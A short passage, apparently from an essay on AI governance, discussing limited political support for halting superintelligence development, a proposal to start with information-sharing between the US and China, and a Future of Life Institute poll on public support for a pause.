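Neither plan has much political support yet. Scher and colleagues propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information, because they judged in mid-2025 that the American and Chinese governments were not worried enough to agree to a halt. The public may be more willing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, ran the poll.
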